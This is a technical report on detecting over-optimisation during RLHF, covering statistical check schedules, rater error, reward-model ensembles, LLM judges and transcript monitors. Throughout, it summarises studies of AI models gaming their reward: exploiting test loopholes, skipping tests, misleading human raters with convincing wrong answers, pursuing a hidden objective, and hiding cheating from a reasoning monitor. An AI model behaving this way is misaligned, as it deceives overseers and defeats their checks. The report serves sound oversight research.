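Medical researchers face the same problem when they examine a trial's results before it ends, and they usually handle it with error spending. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares the 5% error rate to $5 in a bank account, which researchers can spend across all their looks at the data but can't exceed. *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter* states this formally, dividing the overall error rate α into positive parts π₁ to π_K, one for each of K looks, that add up to α.

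The arithmetic is easy if every check uses new comparisons. To spend π_k at check k, the team sets that check's error rate to

π_k / (1 − π₁ − … − π_(k−1))

The denominator is the chance that no earlier check has raised a false alarm. With five checks and 1% allotted to each, the error rate rises only from 1% at the first check to 1.04% at the last, so the team can use 1% every time. The overall chance of a false alarm is then 4.9%.

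Trials normally analyse all the data collected so far at each look, so the results overlap and the thresholds can be looser. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* gives a threshold of about 1.6% for each of five equally spaced looks under the Pocock method. A team that re-analyses its old comparisons along with the new ones needs statistical software to calculate the thresholds.

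The spending doesn't have to be even. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two standard spending functions, where t is the share of the planned data already collected. For a total of 5%, they are

Pocock type: spent by t = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

O'Brien–Fleming type: spent by t = 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√t)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Share of planned comparisons collected | Even spending | Pocock type | O'Brien–Fleming type |
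|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 1.48% | 0.001% |
| 40% | 2% | 2.62% | 0.19% |
| 60% | 3% | 3.54% | 1.14% |
| 80% | 4% | 4.32% | 2.84% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even or Pocock-type spending is better for checks on a policy than O'Brien–Fleming-type spending, which suits a trial that should stop early only for overwhelming results. The O'Brien–Fleming type is a poor choice here because a policy can go wrong early, and the first check could hardly ever raise an alarm.

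Stricter thresholds need larger samples. A single check that tests for a decline from 65% to 60% needs about 540 direct comparisons. With five checks at a 1% threshold, each needs about 880, and with ten at a 0.5% threshold, each needs about 1,030. Going from five checks to ten raises the total from about 4,400 comparisons to about 10,300.

The team can also keep part of the 5% for unscheduled checks. The total stays within 5% if every check uses new ratings and the team sets the check's share before those ratings arrive.

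### A chart for slow drift

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up declines that are too small to raise an alarm at any single check. Maghsoodloo (2013), in the university course notes *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes the chart as mainly used to detect gradual shifts. Factories use such charts to monitor manufacturing, and ISO's *Control charts* also covers yes-or-no outcomes, which would include whether a rater preferred the newer answer.

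The team compares each checkpoint with the previous one and calculates

z_k = (50% − W_k) / standard error

C_k = max(0, C_(k−1) + z_k − 0.5)

W_k is the newer checkpoint's win rate. The chart starts at C = 0 and raises an alarm when C passes a limit, here 3. Subtracting 0.5 each time stops ordinary noise from building up. Because C can't go below zero, early improvements don't hide a later decline.

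In this invented run, each check uses 400 comparisons, so the standard error is 2.5 points.

| Check | Win rate against the previous checkpoint | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 51.5% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 47.0% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 48.0% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 46.5% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 47.5% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 46.0% | 1.6 | 3.5 |

No single result has a z above 1.64, so none would raise an alarm even at a 5% error rate, but the chart raises one at check 7. By the logistic rule, the policy at check 7 would win only about 35% of comparisons with the policy at check 2. If the decline is real, about 70 direct comparisons between those two checkpoints should confirm it.

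The team can choose the limit using the average run length, which the statistics software JMP defines as the average number of samples before the chart raises an alarm. With a limit of 3, a false alarm comes about once in 118 checks if quality hasn't changed, and a steady decline of one standard error per check takes about six checks to detect. Raising the limit to 4 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer but delays detection to about eight checks.

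### Exploits that appear suddenly

The methods above work best when quality changes gradually, but it can change abruptly. Gao and colleagues cite 2022 experiments that found phase transitions in some reinforcement learning environments. As agents became more capable, for example through larger models or longer training, their behaviour changed abruptly at certain thresholds and true reward fell sharply.

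*Steering RL Training* (2025) shows how quickly a language model can learn to exploit a loophole in its reward. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Each prompt named the function that would test the solution, and a loophole let the model replace that function with its own. Before training, the model exploited the loophole or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. In every run the team observed, exploitation took over within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models exploited the loophole on about 79% of the evaluation problems. A full run of 200 steps took about three hours, so exploitation took over in less than two, and a human check with a one-day turnaround would have returned its results after the run had finished.

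The reward in that experiment came from running tests, so the speed may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model. But a 2026 follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found exploitation in tasks closer to a chat assistant's work. The same Qwen model learned to flatter users in medical conversations and to make up facts in biographies.

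A check that finds nothing wrong may give no reassurance if a reward hack is about to spread. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on writing tasks and secretly rewarded it for using a chosen word. In the run it analysed most closely, the share of outputs containing the word rose from almost nothing to about half in roughly 20 steps. Rarer words also spread, but took longer. "Copper" appeared in 0.31% of stories at first and in half of them by step 45. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. A random sample of 400 stories from the initial model would have had a 53% chance of containing no "Tuesday".

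Exploitation can stop for a while and then return. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models learning to code tried to cheat during the first 10 steps and failed. They went back to legitimate solutions until about step 25, then found a way to cheat that worked. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds. Someone who checked at step 20 would have seen that the attempts had stopped and might have concluded that the danger was over.

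Past runs give only a rough idea of when to check. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first step at which half of the sampled outputs were exploits. When they used five real runs to predict the median onset of five more runs with the same settings, the average error was about 24%. Onset could also come earlier when the model generated more answers per prompt during training or trained on easy problems first, so an old schedule may not be reliable after a change to either setting. Deng and colleagues also predict the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, which is a more cautious figure for planning than the median.

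Because these exploits spread so widely, very small samples can catch them. If an exploit is in half of all outputs, ten random outputs will miss it about once in 1,000 times. If it is in a tenth of them, 22 outputs have a 90% chance of including one. An engineer can read that many in a few minutes, several times a day. However, the engineer must also recognise the exploit, which can require comparing outputs. A mention of Tuesday looks normal in one story but would seem odd in five out of ten.

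### Ratings that arrive too late

A problem can begin at any point between two checks, so on average half an interval passes before the next check samples the policy, and the team must then wait for the ratings. Suppose training runs at 1,000 steps a day, checks are 1,000 steps apart and ratings take a day. On average, the team learns of a sudden problem 1,500 steps after it starts. Halving the interval between checks would shorten this delay by 250 steps, while halving the wait for ratings would shorten it by 500.

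*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a training run that went wrong while the researchers were asleep, so they noticed the problem only when training had finished. They were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest ratings while keeping its output in natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent.

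The cause was a software bug, not over-optimisation, but a quick human check would have caught either. The paper suggests letting any labeller halt training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. This implies that labellers could see the outputs during the run but could not stop it. A fast check is useful only if someone who sees the result has the authority to act, including at night.

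The same project also tried something close to continuous checking. In the runs that collected ratings throughout training, labellers compared the current policy with the initial model at a constant rate, and the system paused training whenever the labels fell too far behind. This pace made quality control harder. By the time the labelling company identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers, and the team often discovered drops in label quality only after a run had ended. It planned to collect labels in batches in future. For human checks, this is a reason to use larger batches for careful comparisons and a separate, faster process for emergencies.

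### A worked schedule

Suppose the company training the customer assistant plans a run of 8,000 steps over eight days, without a KL penalty. Based on earlier runs, it expects d to rise by about 1 every 1,000 steps. These numbers are invented.

| When | What people do | Amount | What it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 250 steps | An engineer reads random outputs | 20 outputs | Exploits that have spread widely |
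| Each time d rises by 1, or after 1,500 steps at most | Raters compare the policy with the initial model | 400 comparisons | A prediction gap |
| At the same checks | Raters compare the policy with the previous checkpoint | 400 comparisons | A large fall, or slow drift on the chart |
| When an automatic signal changes suddenly, up to three times | An on-call group compares the policy with the last regular checkpoint | 300 comparisons | A sudden fall |
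| When the drift chart passes 3 | Raters compare the policy with the checkpoint from before the drift | 100 comparisons | Confirmation of the drift |

The company divides its 5% error budget among its checks against the previous checkpoint, with 0.4% for each of the eight regular checks and 0.6% for each of the three triggered ones. A regular check raises an alarm if the newer checkpoint wins less than 43.4% of comparisons. The limit is 42.7% for a triggered check.

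With these limits, a regular check has only about a 30% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 60%, but about a 93% chance of detecting a fall to 55%. The drift chart is meant to detect the smaller falls. The chart itself has up to about a 7% chance of a false alarm over eight checks, so an alarm from it leads to another comparison before anyone stops the run.

The whole plan takes at most 7,400 comparisons if the chart raises one alarm. At about 30 cents per comparison, the price Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers in 2023, it would cost about $2,200. If the company needed to spend less, it could run the regular comparisons half as often and keep the engineer's readings, which cost little and are the fastest way to notice a sudden exploit.

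Now suppose that at step 5,300 the policy starts answering customers' questions twice in different words, because the reward model scores those answers higher. Average length jumps within 50 steps, which triggers an extra check at step 5,350. The on-call group returns its ratings in four hours, when training has reached about step 5,520. The policy from step 5,350 has won only 39% of comparisons with the checkpoint from step 5,000. With regular checks alone, the company would have sampled the policy at step 6,000 and received the ratings at about step 7,000.

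## When does the policy fool the reviewers too?

A human check works only if raters can tell when answers have got worse. Most people would notice an assistant that answers every question twice, but they may not notice an invented statistic supporting a wrong answer. If raters believe the statistic, the win rate rises, the prediction gap stays small, and a worse policy passes the check.

### The gap that a check can't measure

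Besides the prediction gap between the reward model and the raters, there is a gap between what raters approve and what the developer wants, which this report calls the rater gap. Gao and colleagues list it as a second source of over-optimisation. It can arise simply because labellers choose options that only appear to match what they want, as in Gao and colleagues' example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

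Ratings can't reveal this gap because they are the thing in doubt. Suppose raters judge whether answers are correct. The share they approve is

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

where c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that raters accept, and f is the share of wrong answers that they accept. In an invented run, c stays at 50% and t at 80%, but the policy becomes more persuasive and f rises from 40% to 65%. Approval then rises from 60% to 72.5%, although the policy is no more accurate than before. A reward model trained on similar people's judgements may predict the same rise, leaving no prediction gap.

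Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons doesn't solve this. It brings the reward model closer to the raters, including their mistakes.

### Summaries that copied the text

In an early example from 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* trained policies to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human labels for each task. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which they did 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labellers still preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons.

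These win rates worried the researchers, who concluded that the labellers were judging something other than the quality the policy was meant to learn. Labellers could work fast by treating copying from the source as a sign that a summary was accurate. Their low agreement with the researchers had been a warning sign. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46% of the time.

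The labellers' judgements were partly justified, though. Their instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each model, the copying policies had 26 accurate summaries for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised models. The human-written summaries were also a weak reference, as Stiennon and colleagues later found for news.

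The paper calls it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same people who supplied its training labels. A high win rate then shows that the policy has learned what those people reward, which may include the shortcuts they take when judging. In this case, a researcher who read 30 outputs would have noticed the copying at once.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024). (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward models in an earlier section.) They chose two tasks with known right answers so they could measure the rater gap directly.

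In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Raters could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it on their own test cases.

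The raters were better than typical crowdworkers. For the reading task, the team hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in training. For programming, it kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. The team paid raters more for correct judgements, and the raters did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

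The team used three rewards:

- A task-specific reward model for reading, trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- A general reward model for reading, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.
- A programming reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
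|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, yet all three runs would have passed a human check based on approval. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

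Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also didn't put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after it, and on programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it.

The team read the outputs and the raters' comments. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the evidence was more believable after RLHF. The arguments also defended one answer throughout, whereas the initial model sometimes switched to the other answer partway through. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for first, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full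 set, while the initial model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the rater's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained policies with correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it had after ordinary RLHF. On the reading task, raters said they were unsure more often, because nothing had trained the policy to make its explanations convincing. This suggests that the persuasiveness came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

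### How much of the result survives criticism?

A year later, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. In about 87% of cases this wasn't enough to answer the question, so the policy could do little except guess and argue well. For about a third of the programming problems, the policy received a cut-off description.

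Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. With the original code, reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer 8-billion-parameter policy and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

They also cut the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the newer model or the new prompts may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

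The original team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that cut-off inputs are common in popular training software, and that they never explicitly rewarded or demonstrated deception. Chandna and colleagues point out that the paper didn't mention these choices and presented its pipeline as standard.

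The criticism is strong on the question of how often this happens, because a competent team would give its reward model the text it needs, and the experiment can't show that RLHF misleads people under those conditions. But the rerun covered only one of the three settings and included no human raters. The original raters saw the passages and still accepted many more wrong answers after training. So the experiment remains good evidence that approval can rise without correctness, at least when the reward can't distinguish a true argument from a plausible one. Nobody seems to have repeated the human evaluation with the training corrected.

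Other recent work is consistent with this pattern but doesn't settle the question. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language became more common on a marketplace task. This shows that satisfaction can rise as honesty falls, but it doesn't show people checking a claim and getting it wrong. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on deception and sycophancy in general draws conclusions too easily from weak datasets and experimental designs.

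### Can investigators find a hidden aim by reading outputs?

Raters see only outputs. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested what investigators could find with more access. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They first taught it about a list of supposed reward model biases, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others on the list that training had never rewarded. One of its behaviours was adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

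Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. They searched the data, probed the model with unusual prompts and examined its internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence, since another team with the same access might have succeeded. But the team was still better placed than a rater, because it could choose its own prompts and follow up on anything suspicious.

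Developers running RLHF have the same access as the three successful teams, so when raters report an odd habit in the policy, they can look for the source of the habit in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Measuring rater error with known answers

The most direct remedy is to measure f, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. In every check, the team includes prompts whose correct answers are known and mixes the policy's responses to them with the other responses so that raters can't tell them apart. The wrong answers must come from the policy itself, because errors planted by someone else would test how careful the raters are, but not whether the policy has become more persuasive.

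If raters judge 100 wrong answers from each checkpoint, a rise in f from 40% to 65% is easy to detect, at about 3.7 standard errors. A more accurate policy needs more prompts to produce 100 wrong answers (about 500 if it is wrong 20% of the time), but raters need to see only those answers and a similar number of correct ones.

Few datasets are suitable for testing whether reviewers are fooled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than forty datasets to find tasks with reliable answers on which both people and AI models still make mistakes, and kept eight. Qualities such as tact have no reference answers to check ratings against, so a team can only assume that raters who are fooled about facts may be fooled about these qualities too.

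### More time, expertise and votes

Comparing raters' judgments with known answers exposes their errors but doesn't reduce them. Giving raters more time must eventually reduce errors, since the right answers in the reading task came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. But none of these studies varied the time limit alone. In Shi and colleagues' data, raters who took much longer weren't consistently more accurate, although they also had AI assistance, which may have caused errors of its own.

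Practice has a clearer effect. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), crowdworkers checked facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool of raters had more experience.

Experts also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

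Having several people vote on each answer also helped Jain and colleagues, raising first-round accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But voting helps only when most raters are right. In the reading task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. If five people voted on each wrong answer, independently and with the same chance of being fooled, the majority would accept 33% of wrong answers at the first rate and 76% at the second. Once a policy fools most people, a majority vote therefore accepts more wrong answers than a single rater would.

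### Evidence helps more than AI verdicts

Raters can also use tools. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI assistance on the sentences where their AI fact-checker was least confident. Search results with quotations from web pages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other kind produced a significant improvement. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better if the verdict was right but significantly worse than unaided raters if it was wrong.

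In the later round, when the raters were more practised, even evidence no longer helped. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

Shi and colleagues found the same danger on a wider range of tasks, using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. With one form of assistance, raters saw up to three possible answers from a Claude model, each with a short justification. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with help and 62.5% without. But on questions that the Claude model got wrong alone, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with it. The comparisons weren't randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. A second method, which used Gemini to break each task into smaller ones, showed a similar fall.

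Human checks are mainly meant to catch what models miss, but an assistant built from the same base model as the policy may well miss the same things the policy does.

Showing raters arguments for and against an answer might make them more critical, but the results are mixed. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for them to solve. The reported accuracy implies that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an argument in favour, and 47% with arguments for and against. Each condition had only 25 participants, so these differences could partly be chance. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, showing people two opposing AI arguments was no better than giving them no help.

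Given these results, the safest way to run the check is to give raters sources, a calculator or a way to run code, and to hide AI verdicts from them. If the team wants raters to see an AI critique, they can record their own judgement before reading it. Shi and colleagues suggest this order but didn't test it.

### Would different raters help?

Raters who didn't label the reward model's training data are less likely to share its labellers' particular habits, such as rewarding copied sentences, but they can still share more general weaknesses. Wen and colleagues recruited new raters, who were fooled by policies trained on other people's preferences. No study here measured how much changing the raters alone reduces error.

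A cheaper test is to have the researchers who wrote the instructions rate a small share of the same pairs. If they agree with each other much more often than with the raters, as happened in 2019, the team should find out why before it trusts the win rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also suggests asking people to describe what is wrong with an output instead of choosing the better of two. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that both faults are real.

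### Why long agent transcripts make this harder

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages, and its transcript records those steps. People can judge short transcripts well. When Shi and colleagues showed raters detailed plans for unsafe actions, groups of three unaided raters judged 89.7% of them correctly. Accuracy fell to 81.2% with one kind of AI assistance and 84.9% with the other.

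Longer outputs are harder to review in full. At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, five times as long as the raters in the reading experiment had. A 100,000-token transcript would take about five hours. If the mistake that matters is in a single step, a rater who reads a random tenth of the steps will miss it nine times out of ten.

Most raters would therefore turn to the agent's closing report, which the policy writes. Training can make that report more convincing without making the work better, much as it produced programs that passed the raters' simple tests but failed the full set. The text may also not reveal a mistake, as when an agent reports that it has issued a refund but the payment system shows that it hasn't.

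Raters can avoid some of this by checking results before they read any explanation. They can run the full tests, open the finished file or look up the refund. They can also pick one claim at random from each report and trace it to the evidence. If a tenth of the claims are false, tracing one from each of 50 reports has a 99.5% chance of turning up at least one false claim, provided the rater can recognise it.

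## Which automatic signals can help between human checks?

A program can cheaply score every checkpoint, and often every output. Its scores are more useful when its mistakes differ from the reward model's. If both overrate long answers, both scores will rise as answers get longer, and their agreement will give the team false confidence.

### Reward models trained on separate data

A team can get a second score from comparisons it already has. Bai and colleagues split theirs into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimised policies against one model and used the other only to score the results.

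The scores agreed early in training but eventually diverged, with B scoring the policy lower. Training looked robust up to about 150,000 samples. Larger reward models were also more robust than smaller ones, and policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on a 52-billion-parameter one. A team that lacks the resources to train against its largest reward model could still use it as the second scorer.

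This method requires one extra reward model and one extra score per output. It also leaves A with half the data, though the effect may be small. Aouad and colleagues estimate that halving the comparisons shortens the useful range of optimisation by about 0.7 nats, although they didn't test this with PPO.

The main weakness is that the two models can share errors:

A's score = quality + shared error + A's own error

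B's score = quality + shared error + B's own error

Optimising against A can raise all three parts of A's score, but it doesn't particularly tend to raise B's own error. The shared error cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the difference mostly reflects A's own error.

Suppose A's score has risen by 3.0 (these numbers are invented). Real quality accounts for 1.0, a bias towards long answers that both models learned from the same labellers accounts for 1.5, and an error specific to A accounts for 0.5. B shares the bias but not A's error, so its score has risen by 2.5. A and B predict win rates of 95% and 92% against the initial model, but human raters would put it at 73%. A therefore overestimates the win rate by 22 points, and comparing it with B reveals only 3 of them.

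For this reason, Bai and colleagues warned that their experiments weren't conclusive. A reward model trained on other people's comparisons, like the one Meta used as a safeguard for Llama 2, should share fewer errors. Divergence between A and B justifies an extra human check, but agreement is weak evidence that the policy is still improving.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained an ensemble of five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data. If the five models score an answer very differently, their training data probably contained little information about how good it is.

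To use this as an alarm, a team could calculate

disagreement = standard deviation over the five models of [ rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y_ref) ]

where rᵢ is the score from model i, y is the policy's answer and y_ref is the initial model's. Subtracting the reference score is necessary because each reward model has its own arbitrary zero point. The team would then look for a rise in the average disagreement during training.

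Coste and colleagues used disagreement as a penalty instead of an alarm. One of their methods trained the policy on

R(x, y) = mean of rᵢ(x, y) − w × variance of rᵢ(x, y)

where w sets the strength of the penalty. Another used the lowest of the five scores, so a single model that didn't overrate an answer was enough to hold its reward down.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests two ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the lowest score, or taking the average and subtracting a penalty that grows with the variance of the scores. In its simulations, a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and the training labels were either all accurate or 25% wrong. Neither method led to over-optimisation under best-of-N sampling, even at N = 12,500. With PPO, both methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty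 of 0.01 prevented it without notably lowering quality. With a single reward model and 25% wrong labels, the KL penalty had to be 20 times larger to prevent over-optimisation, and this lowered quality.

These results suggest that the models tended to disagree about answers that some of them overrated, which would make disagreement useful as an alarm. But mislabelling a fixed share of comparisons is an easier test than real labelling, where many people may make the same mistake. If most labellers favour padded answers, all five models will learn to favour them, and disagreement may stay low while the policy pads its answers. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* notes that correlated errors can persist in ensembles.

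The same paper tested WARM, a later method that averages the weights of several reward models into one. After one pass through the training prompts, an LLM judge preferred the policy trained with WARM to the initial model 63% of the time, compared with 0.4% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. WARM can make training safer, but the merged model gives only one score, so a team that wants to measure disagreement between reward models still needs the separate models.

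### LLM judges

An LLM judge has learned from far more text than the team's own comparisons, so it may avoid some of the reward model's errors. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, judges compared the policy's answers with the initial model's on 256 test prompts. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position, so one evaluation took 512 judgements per judge. A team could repeat this evaluation at every saved checkpoint.

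The LLM judges' ratings fell in several runs while the reward score was still rising. With a 2-billion-parameter policy and an ordinary reward, the win rate began to fall after about 10,000 steps. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the decline started at about 1,500 steps, and the win rate eventually reached zero. LLM judges can therefore detect severe over-optimisation that the reward curve doesn't show.

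It is less clear how well they would catch a subtle decline. Two of the paper's authors and GPT-5-nano all judged the 200 comparisons mentioned earlier, which shows how often the judges agreed.

| Raters compared | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano and annotator 1 | 75.5% | 0.451 |
| GPT-5-nano and annotator 2 | 75.0% | 0.451 |
| The two annotators | 78.0% | 0.527 |

The judge agreed with each annotator almost as often as the two annotators agreed with each other. But all three preferred the policy in about 70% of cases, so the kappa values imply that the judge and an annotator would agree about 55% of the time by chance alone.

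The 200 comparisons came from a run with a modified reward, in which the policy's win rate improved steadily. Nobody measured how often the judge agreed with people on outputs from the runs that went wrong. A judge could agree with people on ordinary answers and still overrate whatever an over-optimised policy has learned to produce.

Judges also have biases. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases towards an answer's position, towards longer answers and towards the judge's own writing. The length bias is a particular problem because many reward models share it. On judges favouring their own writing, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. It would be sensible to choose a judge from a different model family and to run the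 earlier bias tests on both the judge and the reward model.

### Monitors that read transcripts

Unlike a judge, which compares the quality of two answers, a monitor checks a single output for signs of an exploit. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used a monitor while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model to write code that passed tests. The monitor was GPT-4o, prompted to look for evidence of cheating.

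During training, the model found two exploits that worked on nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the researchers could later identify the cases with a simple search and count how many the monitor had caught.

| What the monitor read | Early exit caught | Skipped tests caught | Both exploits combined |
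|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, final output and written reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor flagged the skipped tests first, but the researchers thought they would have found them soon after, since an exploit this common appears in any small sample. The monitor was more useful for exploits that worked on only one or a few tasks, such as finding a reference solution left in the files by mistake. A person reading 20 random outputs would probably miss those.

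Written reasoning doesn't always make such a difference. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, built a collection of agent transcripts called MALT, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The best monitors caught 80–90% of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean ones. For reward exploits, access to the reasoning seemed to matter little, perhaps because the exploit was visible in the code. A team should therefore test a monitor on its own data, with and without the reasoning.

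In RH-Detect (October 2026), Quan and colleagues tested six inexpensive language models as monitors for several kinds of exploit, using 5,021 examples from six public datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a random bad example a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. The models scored from 0.817 to 0.962, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

Monitors performed worse on long tasks with tools. The four strongest models tested on every dataset were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets of multi-step tool use than on the others, and the share of exploits they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Human raters also struggle with long transcripts, so monitors are weaker on the tasks where they would save people the most time.

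These four models were 91–95% accurate on exploits of writing style, such as padding, but they may do less well in RLHF. One task was to write a recommendation letter whose score depended partly on how many positive words it contained, and the exploit was to fill it with superlatives. A monitor that knows the scoring rule can easily see what the writer is doing, but in RLHF nobody has written down what the reward model overrates.

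### What to do with the flagged outputs

Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when exploits are rare. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 of 10,000 outputs contain an exploit, and a monitor catches 85% of exploits and flags 5% of clean outputs. It will flag 85 exploits and 495 clean outputs, so about one flagged output in seven contains an exploit. Checking the flagged outputs is still a good use of a reviewer's time, because a random sample of the same size would contain only about six exploits.

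The team can also use the share of flagged outputs to estimate how common the exploit is:

exploit rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, the monitor flags 5.8% of outputs, so the estimate is (5.8% − 5%) / (85% − 5%), or 1%. If the share flagged rises to 13%, the estimate rises to 10%.

The formula works only while the monitor's error rates stay the same. If a harmless change in style made the monitor flag 8% of clean outputs instead of 5%, the formula would give an exploit rate of nearly 5% when the true rate was still 1%. People therefore need to label some flagged and some unflagged outputs at each human check.

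The monitor should also be kept out of the reward. When Baker and colleagues trained another model against a monitor that read its reasoning, the model improved at first. With too much training, it learned to keep cheating while its reasoning looked innocent, so the monitor was no longer an independent signal.

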